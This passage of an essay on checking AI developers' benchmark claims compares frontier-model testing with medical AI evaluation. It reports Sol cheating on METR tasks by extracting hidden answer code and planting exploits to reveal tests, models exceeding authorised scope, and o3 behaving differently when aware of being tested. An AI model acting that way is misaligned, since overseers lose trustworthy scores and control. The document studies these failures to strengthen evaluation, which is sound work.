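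Academics are more independent but often test old models. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) identified 18,574 papers that evaluated language models. The median paper tested a model 10.45 points behind the best one available at the time on Epoch's index of general capability. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. *Frontier Lag* had to estimate most of the test dates, though, and the median gap was only 3.52 points among the 746 papers that stated one.

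Their findings on disclosure are more worrying. Only 18.4 per cent of the papers they could read in full gave the date of the test. Of the full papers on reasoning models, which can work through a problem before answering, only 21.2 per cent stated whether the researchers had turned reasoning on. A developer who disputes such a paper would struggle to repeat the test, a complaint outsiders usually make about developers.

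### How much the harness matters

An outsider who gets a lower score than the developer first has to check whether both ran the same test. In SWE-bench Verified, a model has to fix 500 real problems from open-source software projects by editing code. Epoch found that changing only the harness could move the score by up to 11 percentage points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. Across three harnesses, the two models' scores ranged from about 55 to 72 per cent, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*.

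A model with better tools for finding and editing files may fix a bug it would otherwise have missed. Epoch sees two defensible choices of harness, the software that gives a model these tools. Testers can use the same simple harness for every model to compare them, or they can use a leading commercial product, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, to find out the most a model can do. Someone who customises the harness for each model can easily end up tuning it to the test.

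The number of problems can differ too. OpenAI tested o3 on only 477 of the 500 problems because of trouble with its computing set-up, and Epoch uses 484. A model that scored 70 per cent on 477 problems and would have failed the other 23 would score about 67 per cent on the full set.

These particular scores no longer matter much. OpenAI dropped the benchmark as contaminated in February 2026 (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026), and Epoch AI now labels it "Flawed" (*SWE-bench Verified*). But a harness can affect scores in the same way on any test where a model uses tools.

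The connection to the model can cause even larger errors. Several companies may host the same open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. In Epoch's experiment, GLM-4.6 scored around 80 per cent on GPQA-Diamond through some hosts and below 40 per cent through others. Some hosts cut answers short or refused requests when traffic was heavy. Epoch counted failed requests as wrong answers, which it doesn't do for its published scores, so the range exaggerates the usual problem. Still, an outsider who gets a surprisingly low score should suspect the connection before accusing the developer.

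### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. A model has to explore each game, work out the goal and reach it, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. The benchmark is a clear example of how two careful tests of the same model can disagree.

GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored only 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh at each move. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction, which summarises a long history,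 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, with about a sixth of the output.

When Astra appeared in September 2026, ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction. The scores below, on games that ARC Prize does not publish, come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

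| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, are the best from each column and come from different effort settings. With both harnesses at max effort, the gap is 35.9 points. Effort changes the score a great deal on the Standard harness but hardly at all on the Provider Adapter. Astra scored far higher on the Provider Adapter with reasoning turned off than on the Standard harness at max effort.

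ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies through the same minimal interface, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model performs with the memory features its developer designed for it. OpenAI had argued in July that testers should use these features because its own products do. That is a good argument for a customer who wants to know what Astra can do in those products, but it doesn't help someone comparing Astra with a rival tested on the Standard harness. ARC Prize can re-run the Provider Adapter version of the test, but it cannot see the reasoning that the adapter preserves.

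ARC Prize labelled the two conditions clearly, but many readers still saw a misleading comparison. News coverage widely compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The Next Web admitted in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had made this mistake itself. Astra's score on the Standard harness was 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large improvement on Sol's.

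### Three results from the same runs

Two testers who agree on the model, the tasks and the harness may still score the same behaviour differently. METR measures models by their 50 per cent time horizon, which *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines as the time people need for the software tasks that a model solves with 50 per cent probability.

METR (2026) detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested on the same type of harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests.

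METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave Sol a horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, but left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

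The first rule makes sense for a customer, who wants the work done properly. But it may understate what the model can do, since a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly, and that is a serious drawback in a test for dangerous capabilities. To judge how capable Sol was, METR fell back on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI, the company it was checking. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

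A re-run can also repeat a mistake. A small model called IQuest-Coder beat much larger ones on SWE-bench because its test environment mistakenly included the projects' later history, and the model read the fixes there. Anyone who re-ran it in the same environment would have reproduced the score.

A time horizon needs interpretation even when there is no cheating. Fithian reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for the systems. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

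METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, described in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that in one of these tasks, models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and the researchers found none useful. A second team that repeated this task would need its own expert judges, who might disagree with METR's.

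### How many runs are enough

The Michigan study covered tens of thousands of hospital stays, but long agent tasks are expensive, so testers may run only a few. If a developer reports 6 successes in 10 runs and an outsider repeats the test and gets 3 in 10, the developer appears to have reported twice the true rate.

The Wilson interval gives a range of true success rates that are reasonably consistent with a result. For a success share p in n independent runs, its limits are

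(p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. The simpler formula found in most textbooks works badly for small samples. After ten failures in ten runs, for instance, it gives a margin of error of zero.

The 95 per cent Wilson limits are about 11 and 60 per cent for the outsider's 3 successes in 10, and about 31 and 83 per cent for the developer's 6 in 10. The ranges overlap heavily. If the true rate were 45 per cent in both tests, a gap of three or more successes would occur in about a quarter of such comparisons. The outsider's result therefore neither refutes nor confirms the developer's claim.

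If the results were 30 and 60 successes in 100 runs each, the intervals would be about 22 to 40 per cent and 50 to 69 per cent, and the disagreement would clearly need an explanation. But extra runs can be expensive, since Astra's best run on the Standard harness of ARC-AGI-3 cost $26,098 and ten repetitions would cost more than $260,000. Ten attempts at one task also give little information about performance on other tasks.

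The same arithmetic applies to small differences on larger tests. Epoch ran gpt-oss, an open-weight OpenAI model, on GPQA-Diamond with different prompts and settings and got average scores from 74 to 80 per cent. Because the test has only 198 questions, Epoch could not distinguish those differences from chance.

### Models that outsiders cannot run

All of this depends on having access to the model. OpenAI published test results for GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026, when only a small group of trusted partners could use it (OpenAI, *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card*, 2026). METR had access and published its evaluation the same day. Everyone else had to wait for general release to check the scores.

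Some claims may never be checkable by re-running a released system. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports that METR's estimate of how much AI development at Anthropic had sped up was higher than the 1.7-fold acceleration in the system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5, because METR included data from models that Anthropic had not released. Anthropic also removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Readers without special access cannot re-run those models and have little else to check the estimate against.

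Customers also can't repeat a test that left out the product's safeguards, as with Opus 5.5. When OpenAI launched Astra, it reported a new test of whether a model exceeds its authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without production safeguards, while Astra never did.

Developers can also change a model after someone has tested it. A dated name, such as OpenAI's "o4-mini-2025-04-16", lets two testers request the same version, but customers of a hosted model cannot inspect the server to check that they received it. When Epoch tested gpt-oss on Amazon's hosting service through an intermediary company, the effort setting never reached Amazon, and the model performed the same at all three levels. Epoch also found that hosts tend to serve new models with bugs that they fix later, so the same test can give a different score a few weeks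 after launch.

The hospitals in Wong and colleagues' 2026 study could compare Epic's two versions because they could still run the first one. Outsiders can't run a hosted frontier model after its developer withdraws it, unless the developer agrees to bring it back for them.

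## Test sets kept from the developer

Someone who re-runs a public benchmark can confirm a developer's score but can't tell whether the questions were in the model's training data. Medicine's direct remedy is the sequestered test set. A third party holds the cases and correct answers, runs each system on them, and gives the developer only a score.

### Hidden cases in medicine

The DREAM mammography challenge was a public competition in 2016 and 2017 to build software that detects breast cancer. More than 1,100 people in 126 teams took part. *Evaluation of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Assessment to Interpret Screening Mammograms* (Schaffter, Buist and colleagues, 2020) describes how it worked.

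Kaiser Permanente Washington, an American health-care provider, supplied 144,231 screening examinations from 85,580 women. The organisers kept the images behind a firewall on donated cloud servers, where the teams could not download or view them. Each team packed its algorithm into a container, a bundle of software that runs the same way on any machine, and the organisers' system ran it on the images. For each examination, the algorithm had to score how likely the woman was to be diagnosed with breast cancer within a year. The correct answers came from biopsy results.

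The organisers set aside half of the data for training, a fifth for a public leaderboard and the rest for the final ranking. They scored at most nine submissions per team on the leaderboard, to make it harder to tune an algorithm to the test by trial and error. Thirty-one teams entered the final test, which covered 25,657 women, 283 of whom had cancer. The best algorithm had an AUC of 0.858. At the threshold where it caught as many cancers as the radiologists had (85.9 per cent), it correctly cleared 66.3 per cent of the women without cancer, while the radiologists had cleared 90.5 per cent.

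That result was much less favorable to AI than the one in the paper Google had published two months earlier. The two results could both be right, though, because the teams had built their algorithms about three years before and the studies covered different women.

The organisers then ran the top 20 algorithms on 166,578 examinations from Sweden, which they had used for nothing else. The best algorithm's AUC rose to 0.903. The ranking barely changed, with a correlation of 0.98 between the two countries, so it depended little on chance differences in one provider's patients.

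Hiding the images made the algorithms harder to build. Teams that had outside images with the tumours marked did significantly better than teams that didn't. This difficulty matters less when a developer submits a finished product. The rules also required the top teams to document their algorithms and make them freely available, so outsiders could inspect the systems as well as trust the scores.

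Hospitals and regulators need hidden cases every year, not just while a competition is running. The Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC), which American radiology and medical-physics societies set up in August 2020 to collect images of COVID-19 patients, keeps a standing reserve of such cases. Baughan, Whitney and colleagues explain in *Sequestration of imaging studies in MIDRC* (2023) that MIDRC publishes about 80 per cent of its data and holds back the rest. It can draw a test set for a particular task from the reserve without releasing the cases. According to *MIDRC-MetricTree*, MIDRC also intends the reserve for use in regulatory approval.

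MIDRC puts all of a patient's scans in either the public or the hidden part of its data, so a developer can't train on one scan of a patient and be tested on another. It sorts new patients into groups by clinical site, type of scan, COVID-19 status, race, age, sex and ethnicity, then splits each group at random. In a simulation with 5,000 patients, Baughan and colleagues found that this kept the two parts more alike than a simple random split did, except in very small categories. The simulated batch included only 17 American Indian or Alaska Native patients, so the hidden fifth would contain three or four of them, too few to show whether an algorithm works for that group.

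New cases are also useful for comparing products. *Comparison of 21 artificial intelligence algorithms in automated diabetic retinopathy screening* (Kubin, Huhtinen and colleagues, 2024) tested the algorithms on images of the same 156 patients, taken with a handheld camera. This is fairer than comparing figures from each company's own study, because the mix of easy and hard cases is the same for every algorithm. But 156 patients is a small sample for ranking 21 algorithms.

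### How a hidden test wears out

Every score gives the developer a little information about the hidden answers. How much this matters depends on the number of items in the test and on whether the developer uses earlier scores to design later submissions.

Take a test of n items drawn at random from a large pool. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, the chance that a system's share of correct answers is at least ε away from its true success rate is at most 2exp(−2nε²). With k systems, the chance that at least one score is that far off is at most k times as large. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for ε gives

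ε = √(ln(2k/0.05) / (2n)).

With 1,000 test items and 95 per cent confidence, the error is at most 4.3 percentage points for one submission and 6.4 points across 100 submissions. If developers fix every submission in advance, this maximum error grows slowly with the number of submissions, and it would take 64,000 submissions to double the 4.3-point figure.

The number of items matters much more. For 21 algorithms and 156 patients, the bound on the error in the share of patients classified correctly is 14.7 points. For sensitivity, n counts only the patients who have the disease. DREAM's final test covered more than 25,000 women, but only 283 had cancer, so the bound on the error in sensitivity across 31 teams was 11.2 points. The formula is conservative and actual errors are usually smaller, but a lead of two or three points in such a test is little evidence that one algorithm is better than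 another.

The bound fails when submissions depend on earlier scores. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and a submitter knows nothing about the subject. She submits 100 sets of random answers and reverses all the answers in any set that scored below 50 per cent. Then, for each question, she submits the answer that most of the 100 sets now give. After the reversals, the sets are on average about 51.3 per cent correct, and the majority vote combines these small advantages. Her final submission will score about 60 per cent, though she would still get 50 per cent on new questions. With only nine sets, which was DREAM's limit, the same method would score about 53 per cent.

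Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) proposed a partial remedy in *The reusable holdout*. The tester compares a submission's score on the hidden items with its score on data the submitter can already see. If the two scores are close, the submitter is told only that they are close. If they differ, the submitter gets the hidden score with random noise added, which uses up one of a fixed number of such answers. DREAM's limit is cruder but easier to explain and enforce.

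Both methods assume the tester controls every run. A frontier developer with its own copy of a test can score each new checkpoint on it as often as it likes, and nobody outside the company will know how many times it did.

### Questions that have to travel

DREAM could keep its images hidden because entrants sent their algorithms to be run where the images were stored. A frontier developer won't risk sending its weights to a tester, so each test of a hosted model requires the tester to send the hidden questions to servers the developer controls.

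Epoch AI tested DeepSeek-V3.2 on FrontierMath, Epoch's mathematics benchmark. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so Epoch could run the model through another company, Fireworks, "for data security", according to Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Fireworks returned so many errors that Epoch used a random sample of 100 problems from the benchmark's easier tiers, which made the score less precise.

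When OpenAI's API kept timing out, Epoch AI ran GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website, according to Epoch's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. The test covered 48 problems, 20 of which Epoch had withheld from OpenAI.

Developers can promise not to store what a tester sends. These no-retention terms guard against the most likely accident, in which someone adds logs containing test questions to the training data. But the tester can't verify that the developer deleted anything, and the terms don't prevent anyone from copying the questions as they arrive. In the forum discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, one participant guessed that the odds were "at least 2:1" against OpenAI taking questions from its logs, citing bad publicity, internal privacy rules and the risk of whistle-blowers. These are good reasons to expect a company not to steal a test on purpose, but they offer less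 protection against carelessness.

A fully offline set, never sent to a hosted model, is safer. Testers can reuse it on open-weight models that they run on their own machines. A hosted model allows only one clean test, because testers then have to assume that the developer could have the questions. One test may be enough to check a launch claim, but testing next year's model requires a new set, and a higher score could then mean that the new questions were easier. Secure hardware that hides the model from the tester and the test from the developer could in principle let testers reuse the same set.

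### FrontierMath and OpenAI

FrontierMath's creators tried to keep the benchmark secret from the start. More than 60 mathematicians contributed problems. According to *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024), the problems had to be new and unpublished, with answers that a program could check and that someone guessing would have less than a 1 per cent chance of getting right. Contributors signed confidentiality agreements and were told not to email their problems or write them in online editors.

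Many contributors didn't know that OpenAI was paying for the benchmark. Epoch AI's contract barred it from disclosing the funding until around the time OpenAI announced o3. Epoch then explained that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and had access to all the statements and solutions, except for 50 solutions that Epoch would withhold. Epoch could test any model on the problems and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.

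Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch wrote in the forum discussion that there was a "verbal agreement" not to train on the problems. A contributor answered that even a written agreement wouldn't be very reassuring, because it was unclear how anyone would check compliance and because people often don't notice that they are training on test data. Others pointed out that OpenAI could benefit without training on the problems, by scoring many small experimental models on them and keeping whichever changes raised the score. DREAM's submission limit restrained this kind of trial and error.

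A written contract would still have been better. It could have covered this use as well as training, and a whistle-blower could have pointed to a definite breach. But nobody can enforce a contract against a violation that goes undiscovered.

Epoch also had not finished the held-out part when OpenAI announced that o3 had scored over 25 per cent. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, later wrote that he personally believed the score was legitimate but that Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test.

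By the time of GPT-5.4, OpenAI had the statements of all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 of FrontierMath, the main part of the benchmark, and the solutions to 237 of them. It also had 28 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4, the hardest part, with their solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives these numbers and compares the model's scores on the problems OpenAI had and those it did not. The table also includes the earlier result for GPT-5.2 Pro.

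| Model and tier | OpenAI had the solutions | Held out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |

Epoch AI found neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences statistically significant, and it took GPT-5.2 Pro's result as "no evidence of over-fitting". That is true, but the samples are too small for this to be very reassuring. The 10-point gap in Tiers 1–3 has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, so the data are consistent both with no contamination and with OpenAI's access having raised the score by more than 20 points.

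The Tier 4 results are stranger, because both models did much better on the problems that OpenAI didn't have. An older model, GPT-5 Pro, followed the same pattern. Five of the eight problems it solved were held out, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Contamination can't explain a gap in this direction. The held-out problems may be easier, which would make them a poor baseline for detecting contamination. Contamination could have raised the scores on OpenAI's 28 problems and still left them below the scores on the other 20.

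Epoch could look into this by comparing OpenAI's models with models from developers that had none of the problems. If Claude and Gemini models also do much better on the held-out 20 than on the other problems, the held-out 20 are probably easier. If that gap is larger for Claude and Gemini models than for OpenAI's, contamination becomes a more serious possibility.

In FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, OpenAI had the statements of the held-out problems but not their solutions. Withholding solutions works only while the problems are hard to solve, because a company whose model can solve nearly all of them can produce most of the missing solutions itself.

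The answer to a secret problem may also already be public. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The mathematician who wrote the problem had not known about the preprint.

### Errors in a secret answer key

When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, mathematicians who reviewed a random sample of the problems a second time for Epoch found errors in about 1 in 20. In October 2025, Epoch's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* cited an original error estimate of 7 per cent and used 10 per cent as a cautious figure. In May 2026, Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. For the corrected version of 12 June, Epoch fixed 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, or 42 per cent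 in all, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

Epoch AI probably misjudged what models could do because of these errors. Its October 2025 study found that models had between them solved 57 per cent of the private problems in Tiers 1–3 at least once. It estimated that further runs would raise this to 70 per cent at most. After allowing for errors in 10 per cent of the problems, it concluded that about 20 per cent were likely out of reach for the models available then.

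But the later review found errors in 128 of the 300 problems in these tiers, or 43 per cent. The remaining 57 per cent matches the share that models had solved at least once, so models may already have solved nearly every sound problem. The match may be partly luck, because some problems with errors can still be solved. Even so, many of the problems that seemed too hard for AI were probably flawed.

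The errors affected comparisons between models less than they affected the scores. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all the models scored higher on the corrected version, while their rankings stayed similar. This makes sense if the errors had lowered all the models' scores by similar amounts. A faulty answer key could therefore undermine a developer's claim to have solved a certain share of the problems more than a claim to have beaten a rival.

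Secrecy probably delayed the discovery. When several strong models agree on an answer that differs from a public benchmark's key, anyone who notices can ask whether the key is wrong. Few people could do that with FrontierMath, and Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to share the commissioned problems.

Publication alone would not have been enough to catch the errors, though. One of the few problems Epoch AI did publish, in a set dated February 2025, had a mistake in its statement that Epoch AI corrected only in January 2026. Several models had been answering the problem correctly as written, but their answer did not match the key. Checking a problem can take a specialist days, and the second reviewers at launch, who could see the problems, still found errors at only about an eighth of the rate that emerged later.

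Epoch seems to have found the faults because models had improved. It found faults in two Tier 4 problems while evaluating GPT-5.2 Pro, then found the rest with help from AI. DREAM needed such a review less because its correct answers came from biopsies rather than from the person who wrote the question.

Anyone can inspect a public test such as SWE-bench Verified, but the fixes for its coding problems are public too and can end up in training data. OpenAI dropped that benchmark as contaminated after an audit, and later withdrew its recommendation of another, SWE-bench Pro.

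A tester could reduce both risks by publishing a random part of a hidden test each year and replacing it. Outsiders could then estimate the error rate in the part that stayed hidden. Thirty random problems from the original FrontierMath would have included about 13 with errors, enough for a few determined mathematicians to see that the test was seriously flawed. The tester could no longer use those 30 problems, but the check seems worth that loss.

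### Running out of questions

Within two years of its launch, FrontierMath was nearly useless for comparing the best models. In November 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues found that no leading model could solve more than 2 per cent of the problems. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 solved 87 per cent of the corrected Tiers 1–3 and 88 per cent of Tier 4. In September, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra "saturates" Tier 4 with a score of 98 per cent.

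The corrected Tier 4 has 43 problems, two of them public, so a score of 98 per cent means Astra missed one. A rival that solved them all would be ahead by a single problem, which could easily be luck. The test can still identify a weak model, but a developer can't use it to support a claim that its model is the best.

Mammography tests don't run out in this way, because software and radiologists still miss cancers and new women attend screening every year. Epoch AI had to pay mathematicians to invent each FrontierMath problem, and a participant in the forum discussion put the total cost at between $400,000 and $2 million. Replacing such a test every two years takes steady funding, and the companies that can most easily provide it are those whose models the test measures. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath. xAI paid Epoch to evaluate Grok 4, although Epoch signed no confidentiality agreement and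 kept the right to publish whatever it found.

New questions would not settle what a score represents. DREAM's examinations came in sequence from two screening programmes, so its results estimate how an algorithm would perform on the next woman screened in a similar programme. Nobody has a comparable list of the tasks that people might give a general-purpose model. FrontierMath's contributors wrote hard problems with answers that a computer can check, which leaves out much of mathematics. The error bound accounts for chance in drawing items from a larger pool, but the contributors did not draw these problems from one.

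Epoch AI's newest test set contains only unsolved problems, so developers can't train on the solutions. Epoch asked the mathematician Thomas Bloom to choose his favourites among the unsolved problems associated with Paul Erdős, and he picked 68, about a tenth of those still open in August 2026. It would be remarkable for a model to solve half of them. But Epoch admits that the selection is "highly subjective", so the score would not be an estimate of how many other open problems the model could solve.

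Customers can get closer to DREAM's position by testing a model on their own work. A law firm could draw 200 of last year's assignments at random, remove the clients' names and have its partners grade the model's answers without knowing who wrote them. The model's score would be within 9.6 points of its true success rate on that firm's work, as those partners judge it. The developer could not have prepared for the assignments unless someone at the firm had already pasted them into a chatbot. A firm with different clients would have to run its own test.

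## Controlled access for outside investigators

Someone has to see the developer's records to check whether it ran its published tests as described, how many attempts a score took, and which findings it left out. A hidden test can't establish any of this because it only measures how a model does on the tester's own questions.

In 2020, the least Haibe-Kains and colleagues would accept from Google was this kind of access for a few trained, independent investigators. The public would then rely on those people, who had examined the material themselves.

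For a frontier model, the equivalent material would be the test items, transcripts of the model's answers, the grades and a log of every run. With these, an investigator could recompute a score, count the attempts and see which tasks the developer had excluded, without access to the weights. Outside investigators usually get an early copy of the model to test but very little of this material.

### What each level of access can check

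Structured access is controlled use of a model or its records by approved outsiders. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) classify such access by what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it and how long they have. They combine these into three levels, AL1 to AL3. The table adds ordinary public use for comparison.

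| Access | What the investigator gets | What it helps to check |
|---|---|---|
| Public use | The product on sale, with its safeguards | The released system's score on a given test |
| AL1 (black-box) | Versions without refusal training, filters switched off, the model's raw reasoning | Whether the model can do something dangerous, and how much the filters stop |
| AL2 (grey-box) | AL1, plus further training on the investigator's own data and the probabilities of possible answers | Upper limits on ability, rare behaviour, how well safeguards survive an attack |
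| AL3 (white-box) | AL2, plus the model's internal states and the developer's full test reports and transcripts | Whether the model is hiding an ability, and whether the developer's own figures are right |

AL1 matters most for claims that a model cannot do something. When a publicly sold model fails to help with a weapon, it may lack the knowledge, or a filter may have blocked the answer. If a version without filters or refusal training also fails, lack of knowledge is more likely. The model's written reasoning may also show whether it tried and failed or held back.

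The probabilities available at AL2 make rare behaviour easier to find. A language model chooses each word from a list of candidates, each with its own probability. Suppose it gives a dangerous one-word answer 1 per cent of the time. An evaluator who can only sample answers has a 37 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of missing it in 100 tries, while one who can read the probabilities finds it on the first. Reading probabilities works less well for long agent tasks, where the outcome depends on thousands of such choices. AL2 also lets evaluators train the model further, which can bring out abilities that safety training has suppressed but not removed.

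At AL3, investigators can read and alter activations, the numbers a network computes while processing an input. Researchers have used such methods on open-weight models to find harmful behaviour that prompting alone missed. According to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, no outside evaluator had tried them on a closed model as of January 2026.

Time can limit an investigation as much as access does. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A week is enough to run existing tests, but it leaves little time to design new ones or repeat a run that went wrong.

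The taxonomy makes full test reports and transcripts available only at AL3, alongside the most sensitive kinds of access to the model itself, which is odd for anyone who wants to check a published score. At AL1, the developer need only make assertions about its internal tests, as OpenAI did when it told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own results. In the mammogram dispute, the table of predictions and labels was a smaller request than the model. Disclosing transcripts before giving access to the model makes more sense here as well. If transcripts are too sensitive to publish, an investigator can read them in a locked room at the developer's office. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues allow companies to mix levels, so a developer could disclose transcripts first under their scheme.

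### How sure an auditor can be

Even deep access to a model covers only what the developer chose to show. An investigator could spend a month examining one checkpoint and never learn that the company was running a stronger one internally. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade audits by how far a reader can rely on their conclusions. They also give cost estimates, which they describe as very uncertain.

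| Level | Length and estimated cost | What auditors can detect | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Cherry-picked results; careless safety practice | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
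| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment, including major secret training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including small hidden runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

AAL-2 is the first level that meets the medical minimum. Auditors at this level re-run a sample of the company's internal tests to see whether it ran them as described. They also check whether the model they audited behaves statistically like the model on sale, which would settle many of the doubts about which checkpoint produced a score. They still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them, which is probably good enough for ordinary capability claims. The medical disputes were about missing settings, a poor definition of sepsis and a threshold that no longer fitted, all of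 which are mistakes an honest developer can make.

AAL-4 exists mainly so that a government can verify a rival country's compliance with a treaty without assuming the rival is honest. It would require chips that can prove what they have computed, unannounced inspections and several audit teams that are independent of one another. Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-4 infeasible today and AAL-3 very difficult at best. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

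They also propose a rule for refusals, which would cost nothing to adopt. If a company denies access without an adequate reason, the auditors should draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors may when a client withholds its books. A developer could still keep information secret, but auditors would not give it the benefit of the doubt on any claim that depended on that information.

### The argument over white-box access

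Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, thinks black-box testing is becoming inadequate to support claims about how a model will behave. Apollo's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) begins its argument with evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested.

In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo had measured how this awareness affected the company's o3 model. When the researchers removed passages in which o3 reasoned about being tested, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. In a separate comparison, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent when they inserted such passages. Both tests required editing the model's reasoning, which ordinary access doesn't allow.

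Reading the model's reasoning may not be enough either. Anthropic found signs of evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos Preview's internal states 6.5 per cent of the time, but the model expressed that awareness in words only 0.8 per cent of the time. Apollo therefore wants outside evaluators to have access by default to activations wherever they have reason to suspect evaluation awareness, and to any tool the developer's own team used to suppress it.

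The o3 experiment is good evidence that a test can make a model look better than it is. The figures from internal states are harder to interpret. Nobody can independently confirm when a model had detected the test, so 6.5 per cent could be too high or too low. Apollo would also benefit from the access it recommends, but its demand for equal tools is hard to rebut. If a company's researchers needed a method to reach a conclusion, an outsider can't check that conclusion without it.

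The objections concern theft and leaks. Output probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its design. Someone with activations and gradients (which show how changes to the weights would affect the output) might reconstruct some of the weights, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues acknowledge. Evaluators also learn which jailbreaks work, and those who examine several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. At least two frontier developers have already had research secrets stolen, according to Brundage and colleagues.

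These risks vary a great deal with the type of access, so a single answer for every type would be crude. A paper from the British defence institute RUSI (2026) presents an "Access–Risk Matrix" and a list of ways to reduce the risks, both based on input from 39 experts, including people from frontier developers.

The companies' own documents describe a more limited role for outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says that internal teams assess both a model's capabilities and its safeguards, and that third parties support them "where appropriate". OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) likewise presents outside evaluations as a source of additional evidence for claims about capabilities and safeguards. This is a sensible way to get help with engineering, but it has a weakness as a way of verifying claims, because the company decides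 when outside checks are appropriate.

Investigators can use white-box methods without receiving a copy of the weights, either by working on site or through an interface that runs their analysis on the developer's servers and returns only the result. The depth of access should depend on the claim. Investigators need only transcripts to check a benchmark score, but they may also need activations to check that a model isn't concealing its intentions.

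### Certifying a score without revealing the model or the test

The developer of a closed model wants to hide its weights, and the tester wants to hide the test questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) argues that outside evaluation of such models has to protect the privacy of both.

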